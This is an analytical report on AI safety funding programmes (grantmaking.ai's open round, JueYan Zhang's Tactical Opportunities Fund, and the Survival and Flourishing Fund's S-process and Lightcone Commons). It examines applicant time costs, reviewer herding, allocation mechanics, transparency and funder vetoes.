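*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the round, which opened on 29 June 2026. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work that reduces existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who applied by 13 July were guaranteed priority review, and the organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. Applicants did not need a legal entity, but they had to disclose any other funding they obtained during the round. Grantees had to post public progress reports every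 quarter.

Manifund named three reviewers: Leech, Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS. All three were already Manifund regrantors, so the round was open to new applicants but the decisions stayed mostly with familiar people. To try to widen that group, the organisers set aside $100,000 of the $1 million as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other people's applications. Brooks hopes the platform will eventually let unknown grantmakers prove their judgement in public, which would help a field that is short of grantmakers.

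The round drew 581 applications. Its organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects (5.7% of applicants) received money. The average grant was $30,303, which is $1 million divided by 33, so the total appears to include whatever the winning commenters gave.

Judging by the reviewers' endorsements, a lack of money limited funding more than a lack of good projects. If every funded project had an endorsement, 58 of the 91 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding all 91 at the average grant size would have cost about $2.76 million. However, reviewers may have endorsed some projects without firmly wanting to fund them, and those who knew the budget had little reason to be strict about projects near the bottom of their lists.

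The organisers had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In their 14 August retrospective, they wrote that they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans. According to Manifund, they had not announced a second round as of 1 November.

### The hours behind each funded project

The lower the acceptance rate, the more time applicants spend in total for each funded project. If an application takes *h* hours and a share *p* of applicants succeed, that time is *h* ÷ *p* hours. Assuming each application to grantmaking.ai took five hours, the 581 applicants would have spent 2,905 hours, or 88 hours per funded project, of which the successful team would have worked only five. At $40 an hour, the total would be about $116,000 of unpaid work to distribute $1 million.

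The figure depends heavily on how long the form takes. It drops to 13 hours if the form takes 45 minutes, the time BlueDot tells people to expect for its Seed Grants.

It depends on the acceptance rate just as much. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, runs a grants programme for many kinds of project, and its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reported 654 applications and 42 grants. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 37.4% of applications at its busiest. The table applies the same five hours to all of them.

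| Programme | Share of applicants funded | Applicants' hours per funded project |
|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 5.7% | 88 |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 6.4% | 78 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 13 |

Publicity probably explains part of the difference. Astral Codex Ten also advertised the grantmaking.ai round in *Open Thread 441*. That brought in people whom no regrantor knew, which was the purpose of an open round, but it also meant that more people were competing for the same $1 million.

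Funders can waste less of applicants' time by asking for a short application first. For its Alignment Project, UK AISI received more than 800 short applications, invited 101 full ones and announced 60 grants. If a short application takes two hours and a full one takes twenty, applicants spent about 3,600 hours in total, or 60 hours per grant. If all 800 had written full applications, they would have spent about 267 hours per grant.

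A shared application also saves time by sparing applicants repeated forms. Brooks complains that people fill in slightly different forms for five funders. Suppose the same 581 applicants do this, at five hours a form, and each funder backs 33 different projects. The applicants spend 14,525 hours on 165 grants, which is still 88 hours per grant. If one form serves all five funders, the total falls to 2,905 hours, or about 18 per grant. If each additional funder asks for another hour of answers, the average is about 32 hours per grant.

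These savings require four more funders with money to spend. If Makiievskyi's $1 million is the only money available, it still funds 33 grants, even if five people can read each form. An easy form may also attract more applicants, which uses up some of the time saved and gives reviewers more to read.

Applicants can already reuse some of their answers. Brooks told people who had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that they could paste in their old answers, and Lightcone Commons imports applications from both grantmaking.ai and Manifund. A team that failed in July could therefore try again without starting over.

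### What openness changes

The engineers in Warsaw have the most to gain from a public board because nobody on a grant committee has met them. On a board, a regrantor, a rival applicant or a stranger who once taught a similar course can read their plan and vouch for it. If their proposal is turned down, the page stays up and other donors can still read it.

Outsiders can also see why regrantors funded a project. For the eight projects that received the most regranted money in the 2025 cycle, regrantors gave written reasons for 19 of their 25 contributions. Some included awkward facts, as when Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. A private committee can also record such a connection, but donors and rejected applicants would not normally see it.

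The record is less complete for funders that publish little. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, itemises only about 9% of the tactical fund's estimated giving.

In July 2026 a reader, Ethan Cole, warned under Brooks's announcement that reviewers might be swayed by the first few public comments or by well-known names. Cole suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately before the discussion and comparing it with their opinion afterwards. The organisers agreed with the concern. They had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round, and said they might do so in future.

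Copying can make reviewers' collective judgment considerably less accurate. If three reviewers each judge a project correctly 70% of the time and decide independently, the majority is right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of cases. If two of them copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but the project's page shows three endorsements, which make it look much safer than it is. Tired reviewers are more likely to copy. If the three reviewers had divided the 438 applications that passed the screening, each would have had 146 to read in about a month.

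Some grants on Manifund are consistent with herding among regrantors. In March 2026, four regrantors each gave exactly $10,000 to Transluce, a group that builds tools for public oversight of AI. A month earlier, five had supported Forethought. We can't tell from the dates and amounts whether the regrantors followed one another, reached the same conclusion separately, or agreed to share the cost. Regrantors do rely on other people's opinions. Thomas Larsen explained one grant partly by citing uniformly positive references from several trusted people. In Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, the reviewer admitted being poorly placed to judge whether Timaeus's research would succeed, and relied on other encouraging signs. An unknown team will have fewer such signs to offer, even if its proposal is public.

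Some people will not apply in public at all. About one in six of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees opted out of its public reports, even though they already had their money. Applicants to a public board have to reveal their plans before they know whether they will be funded, perhaps to a current employer or to opponents of a policy campaign, and will probably get nothing. In the grantmaking.ai round, 548 applicants were unsuccessful. In April Brooks had promised that all applications, reviews and decisions would be public, but by June, before the round opened, the organisers had allowed applicants to keep certain sensitive details private. Anyone can also ask not to have a profile in the database. These concessions protect people but give donors less information.

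A reader named Chris asked in April how carefully the team had studied the harm such a platform might do. Brooks replied that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants could start competing for popularity, but thought all of these risks manageable with effort. One idea for handling criticism was to have an AI system check comments before they appeared. Another was to show negative comments only to verified donors, which would weaken the case for openness because the public wouldn't see the doubts about a project.

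A board also has no money of its own. Manifund raises its regranting budget from donors each year, and grantmaking.ai spent its one donor's $1 million in a month. Brooks wants to recruit more donors, especially individuals with $100,000 to more than $10 million to give, and run custom rounds for them. Many likely candidates work at AI companies. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been AI company employees, and it now wants them to pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

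That would bring in new money, but it would also make the boards depend more on how a few companies perform. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely those companies were to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter would have guessed above 10%. Chen suspects that established donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could leave the boards and the funds without money at the same time.

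## The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund: quick grants from one manager

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to make grants quickly, so that good projects with deadlines don't fail because no funder can decide in time. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, has run it since September 2023, and its staff amounts to about one full-time post. Unlike a public board, where anyone can ask for money and follow what happens next, the fund has no application form, and outsiders can see only a small part of what it gives.

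Several donors supply the money and let Zhang choose the grants. An unfinished note by Manifold Markets (2025) described them as people who each give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. The fund's description of itself, on Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, mentions governance, technical alignment and the evaluation of AI systems, but not field-building. Several of the fund's public grants nevertheless helped people enter the field or paid for organisations that others in it rely on.

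### How fast the fund has grown

The fund publishes no annual accounts, so outsiders must piece together its growth from short profiles. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, an undated biography, gives the smallest figures, with more than $10 million raised and more than $7 million paid out since September 2023. These figures probably date from around the end of 2024, because Manifund's estimates also imply that the fund paid out about $7 million before 2025. By the summer of 2026, the fund had raised about $30 million. On 1 November 2026, its own description listed more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed, some of which it may not yet have paid.

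Estimates of its yearly giving vary much more. In the summer of 2026 Manifund put it at $10 million, apparently by dividing $30 million by three years. By November Manifund expected $40 million for 2026 alone. Its grants database, Trace, lists $25 million for 2026 and $47 million since the fund began. The second figure is well above the roughly $30 million the fund reports raising, so either the fund's total is out of date or the estimates are too high.

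Zhang has made 150 grants in about three years, or roughly one a week. If the fund had committed exactly $30 million, the average grant would be $200,000. At that size, giving away $40 million in a year would take 200 grants, or four every working week. That is about $800,000 a week, compared with the roughly $600,000 that Coefficient Giving expected of a new grantmaker. Unless he hires someone, he will have to make larger grants or spend less time on each.

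### People who had to start on time

One of the fund's earliest public grants went to an American doctoral student known only as J. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had already cited J's work in papers for the UK AI Safety Summit, offered him a temporary post. Zhang explained the $13,000 grant in *Stipend to enable a US PhD student to move to the UK*. Because of pre-employment checks, J would receive no salary for at least a month and a half after he arrived. The department wouldn't pay his airfare, and subletting his home would cover only part of his rent. Zhang thought these costs might stop J from going, or at least make him extremely anxious about it. The department would pay J's salary once he started, so a fairly small grant could secure months of work.

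The Transformative AI Fund now aims to decide in six to eight weeks, which is about as long as the gap in J's pay. With a wait that long, he might have had to turn down the job before hearing back. The old Long-Term Future Fund was often faster, but some applications took months, and J couldn't have known whether his would be one of them.

Another early grant of $3,000 covered visa fees for an American researcher taking a temporary post at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Manifund. Zhang's profile doesn't explain the grant, but people generally have to pay for a visa before they can start work, and a large foundation has little reason to consider such a small request.

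Zhang also has less reason to consider one now. The fund's grants through Manifund averaged about $100,000 in both 2025 and 2026. BlueDot has since started offering grants of up to $20,000 and decides on them in five days on average, so J and the visa applicant could now apply there.

The deadline was firmer for a researcher called H, who had won a place on a computer science doctorate at a leading British university. Manifund's *Funding researcher on frontier AI governance inclusive of Global Majority* lists £33,370 for the first year's tuition, £24,420 for living expenses and about £6,500 for a visa. With currency conversion, that came to $87,543. H couldn't get a British student loan and had to confirm the place before hearing from other funders. Coefficient Giving now allows itself up to three months for training and career-support applications, which could easily have been too long.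 H has since marked the project complete, but the budget covered only one year of tuition, so H presumably needed other money to finish the degree.

### Companies short of cash

Zhang also makes investments and loans. Equistamp, a company that supplies engineers to build tests of AI systems, needed $400,000 even though it was profitable. It paid its staff weekly, but most clients took 30 days to pay and the European Commission paid every six months. Manifund's *Operating Capital for AI Safety Evaluation Infrastructure* reports that Equistamp had $192,000 in hand and was turning down work.

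A company in this position needs cash equal to roughly its monthly wage bill times the number of months it waits for payment. With $192,000, Equistamp could cover wages of $192,000 a month if clients paid after one month, but only $32,000 a month if they paid after six. Another $400,000 would raise those limits to $592,000 and about $99,000.

The US government's small-business loan programme had turned Equistamp down because one of its founders was British and new rules required fully American ownership. Equistamp had also asked Open Philanthropy for between $200,000 and $1.3 million, and was still waiting for an answer when it posted its request on Manifund. This is the clearest public case of Zhang helping an organisation while a larger funder was still deciding, though it doesn't show how long either funder took.

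One reader called the deal a business loan disguised as a grant. Christopher Canal, Equistamp's chief executive, replied that the company would have preferred a loan but couldn't get one, and the reader apologised. The fund instead received a SAFE, a contract that converts an investor's money into shares when the company next sells shares. The contract capped the valuation for that conversion at $8 million, so $400,000 would buy about 5% of Equistamp even if later investors valued the company far higher. Any proceeds return to the fund's balance for new grants.

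Zhang used the same kind of contract to put $350,000 into Seldon, which runs an accelerator, a short programme that gives new companies money and advice. This was direct field-building, since Seldon planned to bring five to ten AI security teams to San Francisco between January and April 2026. Founders had to move there for a fixed start date, so money arriving in March would have been of little use to them.

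Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund what difference Seldon had made to its first group of companies, which had together raised more than $10 million. Esben Kran, one of Seldon's founders, claimed credit for at least $565,000 of direct investment, less than 6% of that total, and for the success of one company's funding round. Kran also said Seldon had kept out an investor who might have ruined a company's mission. These are Kran's own estimates, but they show why the $10 million is a poor measure of what Seldon added.

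The fund also lent $400,000 to Ink & Switch, a software research lab. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, a member of the lab said the loan would let the team concentrate on its work instead of managing cash flow. The three deals total $1.15 million, a quarter of what the fund has given through Manifund. The fund can use the money to help another organisation later if the deals go well, but if the companies fail, it has in effect made three large grants.

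### When the largest foundation was slow

A second funder can also help when the largest one acts too late. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. It said it was "now playing catch-up" and was glad that Zhang's fund had made some independent grants in the meantime.

Coefficient Giving's admission is fairly persuasive because funders don't often credit another funder with having been right sooner. But Coefficient Giving made it in an article that urged rich people to give to AI safety, and it offered to connect them with Zhang's fund. It also didn't name any grant it wished it had made.

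The fund also couldn't have filled the gap alone. It had paid out about $7 million by the end of 2024, roughly 4% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in that year. Its main contribution was probably to give some researchers another place to seek funding while the largest foundation was undecided. It has also supported Neuronpedia, a technical project that makes open-source tools for studying the inside of AI models. According to Manifund, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use these tools. At least three other funders also backed Neuronpedia, so the fund can't be credited with all of its results.

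### Knowing the right person

J reached Zhang through someone connected to the British department who had worked with him on earlier secondments (temporary moves between employers). J had also written papers with people Zhang trusted. H came through "trusted mutual contacts" and had also worked with the department. Zhang could decide quickly because he already knew what such posts involved and whose word to trust, which let him skip much of the checking that a stranger's application would need.

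The engineers in Warsaw have no such contact. To take up the university's offer of free classrooms in time, they could write to Zhang on LinkedIn or post a proposal on Manifund and hope he sees it. A fund with an open form might answer too late, but they would know that someone had received their request. Projects Zhang never hears about aren't counted as rejections, so nobody can measure how many good ones the fund misses.

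Zhang decides without a committee, so he can fund divisive projects that the Long-Term Future Fund tended to reject because it averaged scores, but he can just as easily fund a bad project that he likes. He has built and led a grants process with 20 evaluators, so he presumably knows what he gives up by deciding alone.

Manifund partly checks the grants it handles. Its founder, Austin Chen, approved the Equistamp deal after speaking to both Canal and Zhang, and confirmed H's details with Zhang before agreeing to hide H's name. These checks give some protection against fraud and legal trouble, but in H's case Chen relied partly on the judgement of Zhang, whose grant he was reviewing. It isn't public whether anyone reviews the grants Zhang makes outside Manifund.

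The fund would also be hard to continue without Zhang. When managers left the Long-Term Future Fund, others took over their work. Zhang's successor would need the money, the donors' trust and the contacts who told Zhang about J and H. The contacts would probably be the hardest to replace.

### The missing nine-tenths

Trace itemises 9% of the fund's estimated giving, or roughly $4.2 million. That is close to the $4.6 million the fund has sent to 46 projects through Manifund, so almost all the giving the public can see is visible because Manifund publishes its grants. The rest is mostly a lump sum, and Manifund describes such entries as best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. As of 1 November, the fund's website showed only "Coming Soon".

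The public grants are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones. Manifund is especially useful for paying individuals and companies because it handles the legal work needed to send them charitable money. Zhang may use other routes for established charities. If the fund has committed about $30 million across 150 grants, those made outside Manifund average around $240,000, more than twice the average on Manifund. The UK AI Security Institute lists the fund as a backer of its Alignment Project, but the size of the fund's contribution isn't public.

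Some grants are kept private for good reason, for example when the recipient is starting a government job. Manifund normally publishes recipients' names and has advised people to use other funders for grants that are unsuitable for publication. It made exceptions for J and H, and Chen wondered whether to charge a 20% fee in such cases instead of the usual 5%.

But outsiders have the most reason to want disclosure in these cases. Anyone can learn that a private AI safety fund helped bring a technical adviser into a British ministry, but the grant page doesn't identify the adviser or whose money paid for the move. The fund could address part of this concern without naming grantees by publishing yearly totals, the number and type of grants, and its policy on gifts from people at AI companies.

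### Zhang's other posts

Zhang sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI. He is also one of about 40 people who can approve quick speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both posts probably help him learn early about promising projects and other funders' plans. If he knows that a project will probably get a larger grant in three months, he can offer just enough money to cover the gap.

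Zhang's roles at other funders also make the fund's judgement less independent of theirs. Its pooled money means it doesn't depend on any one donor, but if Zhang misjudges a line of research, he may repeat the mistake when advising other funders. A team he turns down may encounter him again at another funder, although he is only one of several people assessing applications there. Seldon had received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the year before it sought Zhang's investment. The public record doesn't show whether he was involved in that earlier funding.

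An older profile also lists Zhang as chair of the investment committee at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, and as a board member of three charities. Two of them, Suvita and Family Empowerment Media, work on health in poorer countries and are unlikely to receive AI safety grants. The third, Rethink Priorities, is a research organisation whose work includes AI. Nine-tenths of the fund's estimated giving is missing from the public record, so an outsider can't check whether Zhang has ever funded it.

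## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: many evaluators and one allocation method

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a dozen evaluators in a single round some of the freedom that JueYan Zhang has, as a sole decision-maker, to back a project that nobody else likes. Each evaluator judges the applications, and a program sets the size of every grant by combining those judgements with how much the donors trust each evaluator. According to Manifund, the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since it started in 2019 with Jaan Tallinn's money. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which has ten staff, runs the rounds and arranges the grants.

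### How the S-process sets a grant

Tallinn developed the method, called the S-process, with Oliver Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for "simulation" because evaluators and funders use an app that shows where the money would go before anyone commits it.

For each project, evaluators draw a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much the project already has. They don't propose a grant of a particular size. The curve usually falls, because the first $50,000 might pay a founder's salary while the tenth might add little. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, which start high for the people the funder trusts most and fall as each evaluator directs more money.

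In symbols, let *v*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) be the value that evaluator *i* puts on project *j*'s next dollar once the project has *x*ⱼ dollars from everyone in the round. Let *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) be the value that the funder puts on letting evaluator *i* direct one more dollar after directing *y*ᵢ. The program repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. Find the evaluator *i* with the highest *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ).
2. Find the project *j* with the highest *v*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) on that evaluator's curves.
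3. Give that project a small sum, such as $1,000, and add it to both *x*ⱼ and *y*ᵢ.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who are considering a research lab, the Warsaw engineers' courses and a fellowship for journalists. All the numbers in this example are invented. The funder rates the first dollar Ana directs at 10 and the first dollar Ben directs at 8, and each rating falls by 1 for every $30,000 that evaluator directs. Each evaluator's rating of a project falls by 1 for every $20,000 the project receives.

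The program sends the first $60,000 through Ana. By then her rating with the funder has dropped to 8, the same as Ben's, so the remaining $240,000 alternates between them. Ana directs $180,000 in total and Ben directs $120,000.

Ana starts with the lab. By the time it has $80,000, her rating of it has dropped from 10 to 6, the same as her rating of the fellowship, so she splits her remaining $100,000 evenly between the two. Ben gives all his money to the courses. He likes the lab too, but Ana has already given it $60,000 before he allocates his first dollar, which lowers his rating of it from 5 to 2.

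| Project | Ana's first rating | Ben's first rating | From Ana | From Ben | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 5 | $130,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Warsaw courses | 0 | 10 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Journalism fellowship | 6 | 0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Ben gets a lab he likes without paying for it. An evaluator could exploit this by hiding their enthusiasm for a popular project and saving their money for other favourites. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has served as an evaluator four times, accepts that people can game the method to some extent but thinks that others would notice and that honest answers work well enough.

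The simulation doesn't bind funders, who can change the amounts at the end of the round. They can also make grants that the process didn't recommend.

### One enthusiast is enough

Ana thinks the Warsaw courses are worth nothing, yet they receive $120,000. On the Long-Term Future Fund's scale, a +5 from Ben and a −1 from Ana would have averaged 2, below that fund's early-2023 threshold of 2.5, and the engineers would have got no grant. In the S-process, Ana can't lower Ben's rating. She can only argue with him or convince the funder to trust him less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that excite every evaluator.

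Most of the money goes to AI, but the resulting grants can be unusual. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists examples from Tallinn's past giving, including longevity research, a group that encourages people to have more children, and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

Results from 2025 give a rough idea of how often a project relies on a few supporters. That year, the fund divided its twelve evaluators into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much each track recommended for each grant. Of the 88 grants, 30 came entirely from one track's evaluators. These 30 grants averaged about $150,000, and several supported field-building, including $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research projects in teams, and $289,000 for MATS. The list doesn't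 separate the evaluators within a track, so some of these 30 projects may have had more than one supporter.

A funder who doesn't know whom to trust can also use the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves average everyone else's, weighted so that each person has equal influence. In the example above, its first ratings would be 7.5 for the lab, 5 for the courses and 3 for the fellowship. If the funder passed the round's first $50,000 through it, all of that money would go to the lab, the only project that both evaluators like.

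The simulated evaluator therefore helps projects with broad support. In 2025 it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, although none of the three tracks had recommended more than $170,000. It gave nothing to PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships, because support for PIBBSS was too concentrated, with the three evaluators on one specialised track recommending $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 total.

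### Speculation grants

A main round takes months, so the fund also has a quicker route. About 40 people, called speculators, can each approve grants from their own budget. That budget is typically $400,000 and averages about $500,000, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, but the fund doesn't promise an answer by any date.

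The fund deducts such a grant from whatever the main round later recommends. If a project has already received *Y* dollars and the round recommends *Z*, the project gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). Suppose a speculator gives the Warsaw engineers $60,000 in March. If the round recommends $200,000, they receive another $140,000. If it recommends only $40,000, they keep the $60,000 but get no more. In 2025 the Secure AI Project had received $520,000 from speculators before the round recommended $383,000. Across all projects, speculators gave $590,000 more than the evaluators later thought worthwhile.

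A speculation grant also guarantees a project a place in the main round. Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluators considered in past rounds had a speculation grant. A commenter pointed out to Habryka that evaluators can bring in an application without one if they assess it themselves. Habryka reworded the post but still wouldn't tell applicants to treat the speculation grant as optional.

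A new team will probably find the speculators harder to convince than the evaluators. About 200 applications reached the evaluators in 2026 and the round produced 115 grants, so the odds were better than even for an application that got that far, not counting the applicants the speculators passed over.

Speculators gain or lose influence according to how well the next round rates their choices. Suppose one of them has $400,000 and gives $50,000 to the engineers, leaving $350,000. When the round ends, the program uses the evaluators' curves to calculate that the grant was worth as much as $30,000 of the best dollars granted in the round. Tallinn decides how much to spend overall on renewing speculators' budgets, which might come to $2 for every $1 of value. The speculator would then get $60,000 back and have $410,000. If the program had valued the grant at $25,000, the speculator would have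 broken even, and at $20,000 the budget would have shrunk to $390,000.

This rewards speculators for spotting good projects early, but also for predicting what a small group of evaluators will like. Someone with an odd plan could fail to interest any speculator even if one evaluator would have loved it. Speculators can fund projects that they expect the main round to rate poorly, but doing so reduces their budget. Five of the nine evaluators the fund named in 2025 were also on its public list of speculators. For people with both roles, the program excludes their own curves when it resets their budget.

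### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of it as AI work and $2.5 million as biosecurity. The average grant was $390,000, but 38 of the grants were below $200,000, and almost all were for general support.

About $9.7 million of the total came as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. At a one-to-one match, a team with a $100,000 pledge must raise $100,000 elsewhere to collect all of it, while at three to one it must raise about $33,000. Projects that accepted a pledge instead of a plain grant got a boost in the calculation, since their grants would bring in outside money. The fund wants grantees to rely on more donors, but a pledge is worth less to a team that can't raise money. PIBBSS had to find matching donors for $994,000 of its $1,014,000.

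Tallinn funds $34.10 million of the $63.13 million recommended in the 2026 main round, and Moskovitz funds the other $29.03 million. The table compares each track's recommendations with what the fund had told applicants to expect.

| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $6M–$12M | $14.97M | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
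| Freedom Track (three people) | $2M–$4M | $13.99M | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2M–$4M | $1.80M | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $3.58M | none | $10.40M |
| Total | $10M–$20M | $34.33M | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's forecasts have usually been too low. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists eleven rounds between 2019 and 2024, none of which ended below its estimate. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* announced a larger budget for the Main Track than for either specialised track, but the Freedom Track ended with more than twice as much as the Main Track.

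The track names are a poor guide to what the money paid for, because evaluators could recommend projects outside their track. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) says the Freedom Track is concerned with avoiding concentrations of authority and protecting individual liberties, and the Fairness Track with using AI to help people who have little power. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while projects that had applied under the freedom heading alone received $1.11 million.

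The Freedom Track's size is better evidence of whom the donors trusted. Its three evaluators directed about half of the 2026 money, or $10.4 million each on average, compared with $2.2 million each on the Main Track. Twelve evaluators can therefore have very unequal influence. Applicants can't know in advance whose opinion will count most, and even the evaluators learn how much money they control only at the end.

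The fund published its 2026 results on 30 September and, according to Manifund, had lowered the total by about $1.4 million by 15 October. It warned that details might change again. The $63.13 million also excludes three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which the fund expected to settle in November.

### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

SFC asked each of the twelve evaluators in the main round for about 30 hours of work. That is about 360 hours in total, or roughly one hour for every $175,000 recommended.

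*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the 2026 Main Track evaluators, says the required tasks alone took much more than the expected 30 hours. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each for interest, which leaves about 20 seconds per application. Because the forms were so long, the evaluator read none in full, and colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Mowshowitz, who already knew the process and many of the applicants, has sometimes spent several times the expected hours on a round and still felt short of time.

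Hurried evaluators can also draw curves that don't match their views. One person's curves initially fell to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, so the program would never have used that person's money to raise any project's funding above that amount. They changed some of the curves after a colleague objected. An evaluator who suspected the story was about them replied that the curves had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the complaints.

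SFC answered in the comments and corrected several points. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50. They could divide the closer reading among themselves. SFC checked the software's edit history and found one note that had reverted to an older version and three that had lost text. It also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. One reader used to applying for American health-research grants had found the form easy by comparison.

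The five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions is harder to defend, because some applicants would have changed their plans or run out of money by then. Speculators helped somewhat by approving more than $8 million in April and May, but the main round was nearly eight times as large.

Even so, the evaluator who wrote the post guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific complaints but remained positive about the fund overall. He would gladly have given the projects he chose far more money than the round had available.

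### Who can refuse a grant

Evaluators in the S-process cannot block a project, even if eleven of them think it is harmful. But Tallinn and Moskovitz can each decline to pay for it, and SFC can decline to arrange the grant. SFC did so in 2026, in a way that angered some of the evaluators.

The trouble began with eligibility rules. According to the same evaluator's post, SFC introduced them partly to stop advocacy from taking up a large share of the round, and evaluators spent time on applications without knowing whether these were eligible. SFC doesn't want to work with people who spread messages calling for violence. Manifund reports that it also won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The first rule is fairly clear, but the second is vague enough that a group that organises protests or makes alarming videos could easily be unsure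 whether it qualifies.

On 9 September Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also confirmed that SFC had not gone ahead with some grants evaluators had recommended. Another evaluator wrote that the fund had suggested they wait to write publicly about their main concerns until it had settled its policy in September.

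Part of the confusion was about a new panel of outside organisations. SFC asked the panel's members to give a positive or negative opinion, or to abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC first told evaluators and speculators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls this a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility, and states that the panel has no decision-making power. SFC considers the panel's opinions and then decides for itself.

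SFC has a reasonable case for keeping a veto. It takes responsibility for the effects of grants it arranges, and a method that lets one enthusiast secure a grant will sometimes fund a harmful project. People who work in the same area are also well placed to notice the danger.

But panel members may be judging their competitors. Nine organisations joined the panel, and four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of these four received grants in the 2025 round. SFC shows evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and the funders know who gave each opinion. This lets members speak freely, though a rejected applicant can't find out whether a rival argued against them. Publishing the eligibility rules before applications opened would have avoided much of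 the wasted work and still left SFC free to refuse.

The dispute may recur. SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes more disorder in the coming years, which is also when campaigners would most want to act.

A few weeks later, the funders publicly used their own veto. The September list included a grant for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher whose work the fund had supported with $258,000 in 2025. On 3 October the fund withdrew the recommendation, saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. He kept a speculation grant he had already received, but Tallinn and Moskovitz would not pay the rest.

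Donors are entitled to choose whom they support, and the fund had always described its results as recommendations. But the withdrawal matters for grantees' independence. It came after the public announcement and was about what a researcher had said, not the quality of his research, so anyone waiting for a payment from the fund now has a reason to be careful about what they say in public.

### Lightcone Commons

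Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer a version of the S-process to any donor. Evaluators still rank projects, and donors can rank evaluators. A donor with a trusted adviser can bring that person in and settle on a portfolio in two or three hours. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for donors who need to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and 50 for those who want to pick projects themselves.

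A project no longer needs a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and the process no longer has special tracks or a boost for matching pledges. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, which Mowshowitz plans to do. Applicants fill in four required sections and can edit them later.

When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $3 million and would give the Warsaw engineers up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give up to $150,000. For the first $100,000, the larger donor pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller donor then covers the last $50,000 alone. If any donor changes their budget or choices, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved the result. Donors then have two months to pay, and Habryka bars anyone who fails to do so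 from all later rounds.

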